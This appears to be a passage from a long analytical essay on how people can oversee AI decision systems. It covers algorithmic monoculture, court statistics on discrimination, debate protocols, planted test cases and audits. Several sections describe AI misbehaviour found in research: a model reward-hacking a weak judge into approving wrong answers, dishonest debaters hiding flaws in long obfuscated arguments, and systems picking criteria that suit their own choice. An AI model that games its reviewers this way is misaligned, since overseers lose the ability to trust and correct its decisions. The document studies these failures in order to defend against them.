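Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, took up this question in 2022, beginning with a single employer who, for no good reason, hires only people who enjoy puns. They argue that this may be foolish, but applicants have no general right to have employers pursue their own aims efficiently. The case would be different if the employer had promised to use other criteria or was rejecting people because of their race.

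An algorithm can make equally arbitrary choices if it has learned an accidental pattern in its training data. If only one company uses it, Creel and Hellman don't think the arbitrariness itself is wrong. But if most employers use it, the same people lose most of their opportunities. Harm on that scale needs a justification. An accidental pattern doesn't justify it, and even a pattern that does predict good work may not. Creel and Hellman propose breaking up the repetition, for example by randomly picking, for each decision, one of several models that perform about equally well.

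The first part of the argument applies better to private employers than to public bodies. Courts and agencies often owe people a reasoned decision, so a tenant could object to an arbitrary ruling even if only one city used the system.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm doesn't necessarily exclude more people. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten candidates go without a job whether or not the firms share a ranking. Under a shared ranking, the runner-up at one firm gets the next firm's job. Different rankings would only change which ten miss out. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that an interview is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job, which makes the 20% in the hiring simulation less alarming.

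This is a good reply about jobs, but it depends on a fixed number of places. Deposit disputes and asylum claims have no such limit. If a model tends to decide close cases against tenants, more tenants lose and no other tenant gains.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that several algorithms can together draw on more information than one. They also note that sharing an algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect, because every outcome then comes from the same ranking.

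### Equally accurate models, different answers

Creel and Hellman's remedy depends on predictive multiplicity, in which models with about the same overall accuracy make different predictions about the same person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measured this in eight datasets and found that between 4% and 53% of people received conflicting predictions.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether someone will return to prison after release. Judges consider its results when deciding on parole. Singh and Castillo used records of past releases to build 78 alternative models that performed about equally well in training but gave quite different weights to the same factors.

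For people released in 2019, two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time. Yet for about 30% of these people, the 78 models did not all agree. Both figures can be true because the dissenters were usually a minority. On average, the models disagreed about this 30% as much as they would if 64 made one prediction and 14 made the other. Most people in this group were close to the cutoff between the two predictions, so a reviewer might find either one defensible without realising that the choice of model had determined the prediction.

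Choosing a model at random would be a harsh way to decide someone's parole. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) recommends randomising in some settings but warns against it in criminal justice. Singh and Castillo instead propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the models, on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant.

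Compared with the basic scoring models, the rule cut the share of people wrongly predicted to return from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of actual returners it missed from 17% to 31%. The rule deliberately favours prisoners, and legislators can debate that openly, which they can't do with a bias nobody has noticed.

Human decision-makers may offset some of the arbitrariness in a model's scores. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different past data. They then divided each model's scores into ten bands, and 73.2% of applicants fell into different bands under the two models. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

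Where the models disagreed, applicants were 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted when the higher score was shown, a difference that could be due to chance. The true effect could still be as large as one percentage point, which would matter because only about 4% of these applicants got in. When an AI system makes the decision itself, there is no admissions officer to soften the effect.

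### How courts find a pattern

American courts have long used statistics to find discrimination that doesn't show in individual cases. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how officials in Hidalgo County, Texas, chose people for grand juries, which decide whether to charge suspects. The officials had wide discretion. Over 11 years, they summoned 870 people, of whom 339 were Mexican-American. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population, so a random draw would have included about 688. With a standard deviation of about 12, the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The justices noted that social scientists doubt a selection was random when the gap is more than two or three.

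These figures did not show why the officials had passed over any particular person. But together with the subjective selection method, they were enough to require the state to explain the gap. It failed to do so, and the officials who had chosen the names never testified. The same approach to the deposit disputes would require the city to explain the 560 wins, even if no one had proved any single ruling wrong.

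Chief Justice Warren Burger objected in dissent that the Court had used the wrong baseline, because grand jurors had to be literate and qualified to vote. The majority tried a baseline of 65%, which counted only people aged 25 or over with some schooling. Even then, the probability of such a shortfall by chance was less than 1 in 10⁵⁰. The majority did not rest its decision on this figure, but the calculation shows that an overseer doesn't have to choose between baselines if a lean remains under every plausible one.

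The choice mattered much more in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). A school district outside St. Louis told its principals to hire the "most competent" teachers and gave them almost unlimited discretion. The trial judge examined 55 rejections of Black applicants and found no proof of discrimination in any of them, while an appeals court found it in 16. Over two years, the district had hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black.

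| Where the district's teachers might come from | Black share of teachers there | Expected Black hires | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis city and county | 15.4% | 62 | More than 6 standard deviations |
| St. Louis county only | 5.7% | 23 | Less than 2 standard deviations |

The district wanted to exclude the city, which had been trying to maintain a teaching staff that was half Black. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial judge to settle the baseline, and said that reliable figures on who had applied would be very relevant. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, pointed out that even the lower baseline gave some support to the claim of discrimination. A gap of less than two standard deviations is weak evidence of a lean, but it doesn't rule one out.

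### What an overseer of AI would have to log

To look for such patterns in an AI system's decisions, an overseer would need to record:

- every case the system received, including those the parties settled or withdrew;
- who the parties were, including characteristics that the system itself should not see;
- whether the opposite decision would also have been defensible, in the opinion of a reviewer who doesn't know the result;
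- the version of the model, the exact wording of its instructions and the order in which it saw the options.

The characteristics are awkward to collect because people may reasonably not want to disclose them. But without them, the overseer can end up like the parties in *Hazelwood*, who couldn't agree on whether the records showed how many applicants were Black.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) identifies three sources of arbitrariness within a single model: the order of options, harmless rewording and random variation between runs. If a model tends to pick the first option and the city's form always lists the landlord first, the city can remove the resulting bias toward landlords by changing the form.

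Someone also has to combine the records of everyone who uses the model. Suppose 20 cities each have 50 balanced disputes, and landlords win 28 in every city. That is less than one standard deviation above the expected 25, so no city has reason to worry. Only someone with all 20 logs can see that landlords have won 560 of 1,000.

Searching a large log will also produce false alarms. If an overseer checks 50 characteristics and treats any gap of two standard deviations as suspicious, two or three will look suspicious by chance. The overseer should therefore check whether the same gap appears in new cases before asking anyone to explain it.

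## Which safeguards make the review harder to game, and when is it enough?

A log of thousands of decisions can reveal a systematic bias, but the overseer still has to approve or refuse each decision as it comes. Overseers can organise these reviews so that a well-written justification has less influence on the verdict. Experiments support some of the safeguards for doing this, while others rest mainly on argument.

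### Read the record first

An engineer who starts with the AI system's page of reasons will tend to read the inspection files for signs that the page is right. This is confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. If she reads the files first and writes down her view, she can then compare it with the page.

Her notes need only list the options she would rule out and the facts any good answer must address, such as "Not Park; must address the ambulances and the latest crack measurement." They should not name the best bridge, because she might then refuse every other choice, which would be correctness review. The notes also help her notice omissions, which are hard to spot in reasons that read well.

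People who record their own answer before consulting an AI can still be argued out of it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 and recorded an answer before consulting an AI. In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer. When people started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% still had the right answer at the end.

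Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found a similar shift toward the AI's answer. They asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, then questioned an AI model that they knew was usually but not always right. The probability they assigned to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81% on average. Participants ended up right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer.

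More time for research did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers gave a first view, read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes per question on online research. The research made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. An AI-written list of points to check didn't help either (73% right with the list, 74% without). The freelancers saw the answer before they started searching, so they may have looked for evidence that supported it. To avoid this, the city could have its engineer finish her research before she opens the page of reasons. But none of these experiments compared people who recorded a view first with people who didn't, so the evidence for this order is indirect.

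### Fix the criteria in advance

A fluent system can pick the criterion that suits its choice. It can write that traffic matters most if it has chosen Mill, or that emergency access does if it has chosen Ferry. The council can prevent this by writing the tests before it sees the decision, so that the same tests apply whichever bridge the system picks. It might tell reviewers to reject a choice if its reasons contradict the latest inspection, omit access to the hospital or rely on a factor the council didn't list.

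*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) mentions checklists and explicit criteria among the remedies researchers have proposed for biased judging, but does not test them. In the Reddit experiment, more detailed rules did help the auditor rule out one of two opposite decisions, although nobody was trying to persuade the auditor.

Criteria set in advance have two weaknesses. A system trained against a checklist may learn to write for the checklist, just as models learned to game step scores. The council also can't foresee every problem, such as a river washing out Park's foundations. Reviewers therefore need permission to refuse a decision for an unlisted reason. They should record each such refusal so that someone can check whether they refuse only choices they dislike.

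### Let someone argue the other side

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Debate would also give the engineer an opponent with a reason to point out what the page omits, which she lacks when she reviews alone. The small exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, which showed people arguments for and against an answer, could not settle whether debate works.

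Larger experiments are more encouraging. Carro, Mester and colleagues studied 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, which explains the low starting scores in this table.

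| Study | Help that people received | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Two AI debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One AI adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two AI debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two AI debaters, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

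The comparison somewhat favors debate, because the lone adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Judging from the percentages in Carro and colleagues' study, the single-judge rows also cover groups of only about 90 and 80 people, so chance could explain the nine-point gap between their final scores. Rahman and colleagues have firmer evidence, with 448 sessions of each kind. Much of the benefit they found came from keeping people from abandoning right answers. Among people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with one adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates.

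After a debate, voting helped more than group discussion, which left people's accuracy almost unchanged at about 62%. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were more accurate, at 75%, but they made up only about a quarter of the sample. A city could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to a second reviewer.

Results for AI judges are less consistent. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer and, in a separate role, criticised it, and the weaker model judged. In three pairs, the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage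 points, without making the judge reject many more right ones.

In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in the other two pairs. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a city could test for both conditions before relying on an AI critic. The city might also save money by stopping after one critique, which gave nearly all of the benefit. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

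The strongest result with models comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in which a Google model trained on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model learned to get wrong answers approved, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. With the critic, accuracy also held up after the peak, which matters more in practice because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

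This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every time. Such tricks can also sway people. Liu and colleagues had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case. The researchers gave these tricks to the right and wrong sides equally often, and verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The average trick would probably have less effect, since the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge.

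All of these debates had a right answer. A debate between Mill and Ferry would ask which bridge is better, and the losing bridge could still be a defensible choice. In a reasonableness review, the opponent should argue that the chosen bridge lies outside the defensible range, and should be free to concede, because a critic that must always attack will condemn Mill as readily as Park. Elasky and colleagues allowed their critic to concede. *FindTheFlaws* warns that in subjects where experts recognise good answers better than they can explain them, training by debate might favour the answer that is easiest to defend over the most accurate one.

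### A flaw hidden in a long argument

Debate works best when the opponent can point to one checkable mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe an AI that submits a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function gives a wrong result. The two argue until their disagreement is only about which version of a software library the company runs. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

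A dishonest debater can avoid this by making the argument so long that nobody can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose the case for Park consists of 100 engineering claims, of which one is false. The opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but not which claim to attack. If it picks one at random, it has a 99% chance of attacking a true claim and losing credibility. The judge can't tell the argument from an honest one of the same length. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) names this as the main way a debate could reach a different verdict from a full examination of the argument.

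Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its case into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. If it can't identify a bad estimate, the estimator wins. For Park, the estimator could give each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only

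0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%

The estimator has cast doubt on the conclusion without knowing where the mistake is.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest estimator can on average defeat a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has. An early version of the proof contained an error, which they have since fixed. The method also rejects true arguments whose conclusion depends on small changes in the probabilities. An honest prover therefore needs a case that still holds when the probabilities shift slightly, such as one with several separate tests that each support the conclusion. The city could apply the same principle without a formal debate by asking for a short case with independent supports and distrusting one that fails if any of its 100 steps is wrong.

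### Plant decisions whose status is known

The city can test its reviewers by mixing decisions that experts have already judged among the real ones. Some should be clearly indefensible, such as a choice of Park based on a misread date. Others should be defensible, because a reviewer who refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The reviewers must not be able to tell which cases are planted.

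Suppose the city plants 100 independent bad decisions and the reviewers approve none of them. The true false-acceptance rate could still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of approving none would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

The city can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. If the reviewers had approved one of the 100 planted cases, the limit would be about 4.7%. To lower it to 0.1%, the city would need about 3,000 planted cases with none approved.

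The limit assumes the 100 cases are independent. If they are ten kinds of mistake in ten versions each, and a reviewer who catches one version of a mistake catches all ten, the city has only ten separate tests and the limit is about 26%.

The result also applies only to bad decisions like the planted ones. A reviewer that shares the system's false beliefs, as in the earlier ambulance example, can catch most planted errors and still miss many of the errors the system makes itself. The city should take some of its planted cases from mistakes the system has made. The test will still not cover mistakes nobody has recognised, since experts can't label a decision indefensible until they know what is wrong with it.

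### Trust the test, not the expert

Caputo proposes "deference to audit", in which courts examining an agency's AI tools would rely on tests of the system instead of the agency's expertise. Judges would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had tested the system, tried to make it fail, monitored it, logged every change and had an independent auditor confirm all this. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests missed, but not by asserting that AI is untrustworthy.

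The agency would have to update its file and give notice after any significant change, such as one that moved approval rates by more than a preset threshold. Without this rule, a system could pass its audit and then decide cases quite differently a few months later.

Audits can become a formality. Caputo concedes that judges can confirm that the audit documents exist, but not that they are accurate or that the tests were adequate. He complains that agencies already write "defensive documentation" with judges in mind, and an audit file could easily become more of it, especially now that AI can write one in minutes. He proposes adding more auditors: a unit inside the agency, government auditors outside it, and a central office for the systems with the greatest impact. He admits that internal auditors may share the blind spots of the people they check.

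Auditors may also lack the information they need. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that the company that builds a model knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while the customer knows the use but may not know the weaknesses. They cite Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which provides for something like a driving test for self-driving cars. Such a test suits a machine with one job, but an AI agent may both choose bridges and settle deposit disputes, and passing a test on bridges is little evidence of how it treats tenants.

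Human review can also become a formality. Caputo suggests checking how quickly officials approve an AI's recommendations and how often they overrule them. Someone who approves a 60-page file in 20 seconds has not read it. If an official never overrules the system, the official may be lazy or the system may be good, and planting bad decisions among the cases can show which. An audit should earn deference only if it is possible to fail it. Planted cases can test the audit as a whole, provided that outsiders choose them, keep them secret and publish how many bad decisions got through.

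### When is a reasonable decision good enough?

Suppose the city's AI system settles 1,000 deposit disputes, 100 of them indefensibly, and planted cases put the false-acceptance rate below 3%. The city should expect to approve no more than about three of the bad decisions. If each bad decision costs a tenant $1,000 and the tenant can appeal, further checking may cost more than it saves. Further checking would be easier to justify if each mistake could bring down a bridge.

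The size of the harm matters even if the overseer never makes a mistake, because a reasonable decision can still turn out badly. Reasonableness review accepts that risk, which is easier to do when someone can undo the decision, since the harm then lasts only until somebody notices and reverses it.

It also helps if overseers eventually learn whether the decisions they approved tend to go well, because they can then adjust their standards. But late results don't protect the people affected by the first mistakes. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the fact becomes ineffective for managing risk when AI systems carry out their own decisions.

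Finally, someone has to know which decisions are defensible and which aren't. Doctors who reviewed hospital deaths agreed so rarely that one reviewer's verdict was little help in predicting the next reviewer's. Where experts disagree that much, an approval is weak evidence that a decision was sound, and the safeguards above can't make up for the missing knowledge.

Some decisions fail so many of these tests that people should either make them or closely instruct and oversee any AI that does. Caputo suggests that military uses of autonomous AI may be an example.

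### Should AI have to do better than a competent person?

The defensible range depends on what competent people could justify, which suggests holding AI to the same standard as people. If the city rejected choices from an AI system that it would accept from an engineer, it would send the work back to engineers who make the same mistakes. Caputo similarly thinks people should judge an AI's invented facts by comparing its rate of false statements with that of human officials, which is probably higher than people expect. The law also doesn't hold people responsible for every failure of their machines or agents. Reed and colleagues explain that responsibility depends on what those people could have foreseen and what precautions they took.

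However, what counts as competent depends on the circumstances, and an AI system's differ from an engineer's. Missing a note in an appendix might be excusable for a busy engineer with fifty files, but not for a system that can read all fifty in a minute. The Washington court used much the same reasoning when it faulted eye specialists for omitting a cheap and harmless test. The system can't walk under the bridge, though, so it should say what it was unable to inspect.

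Another difference is that a popular model's blind spot affects every city that uses it, while an engineer's affects only one. Reed and colleagues add that AI agents are less predictable than employees and may tolerate risks that their users would not. These differences justify demanding a more thorough procedure from an AI system and a lower error rate across many decisions, but they don't justify narrowing the range for any single choice. If an engineer can defensibly pick Mill after a proper investigation, so can an AI system.

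A higher standard for the system does not always call for stricter review. Suppose the system improves until only 10 of its 1,000 decisions are indefensible. The overseer from the first bridge example would catch 8 of them but wrongly refuse 99 good ones. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, the participants' own judgment already made the results worse. Overseers should therefore compare their review with accepting every decision, and keep it only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

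### A bridge and a beetle

Suppose a state government asks an AI system whether to release a foreign beetle that eats an invasive weed. Once the beetles breed in the wild, nobody can remove them. The table compares this decision with the choice of Mill.

| | Repairing Mill first | Releasing the beetle |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | Mostly: the city can repair Ferry next year | No |
| How bad could a mistake be? | Deadly if Ferry collapsed in use, but the city can close it first | Loss of crops or native plants across a region |
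| Will results arrive in time? | Inspectors can measure the crack every month | The damage may not show for decades |
| Does anyone know where the range ends? | Engineers agree that Park is outside it | A few specialists, who may disagree |

For the bridge, reasonableness review is enough if the city also keeps inspecting Ferry. Before approving Mill, it should ask its engineers how long the crack can safely grow, and commit to closing Ferry at that point. If it can't afford the inspections, it loses much of its ability to correct a mistake, so it should ask for stronger evidence that Ferry can wait.

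A reasonable case is not enough to justify releasing the beetle. A false-acceptance rate of up to 3% is far too high for a mistake that nobody can reverse, and the government is unlikely to find 3,000 realistic planted cases, or specialists who could agree on the status of each. It can still use the system to search the records of earlier releases and to argue against this one. But accountable people should make the decision and verify whatever they can, such as whether the beetle eats native plants.

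The government could also start with a smaller decision, such as asking the system to design a trial in a sealed greenhouse. Reasonableness review is good enough for that, because scientists can destroy the beetles if something goes wrong and will have results within months.
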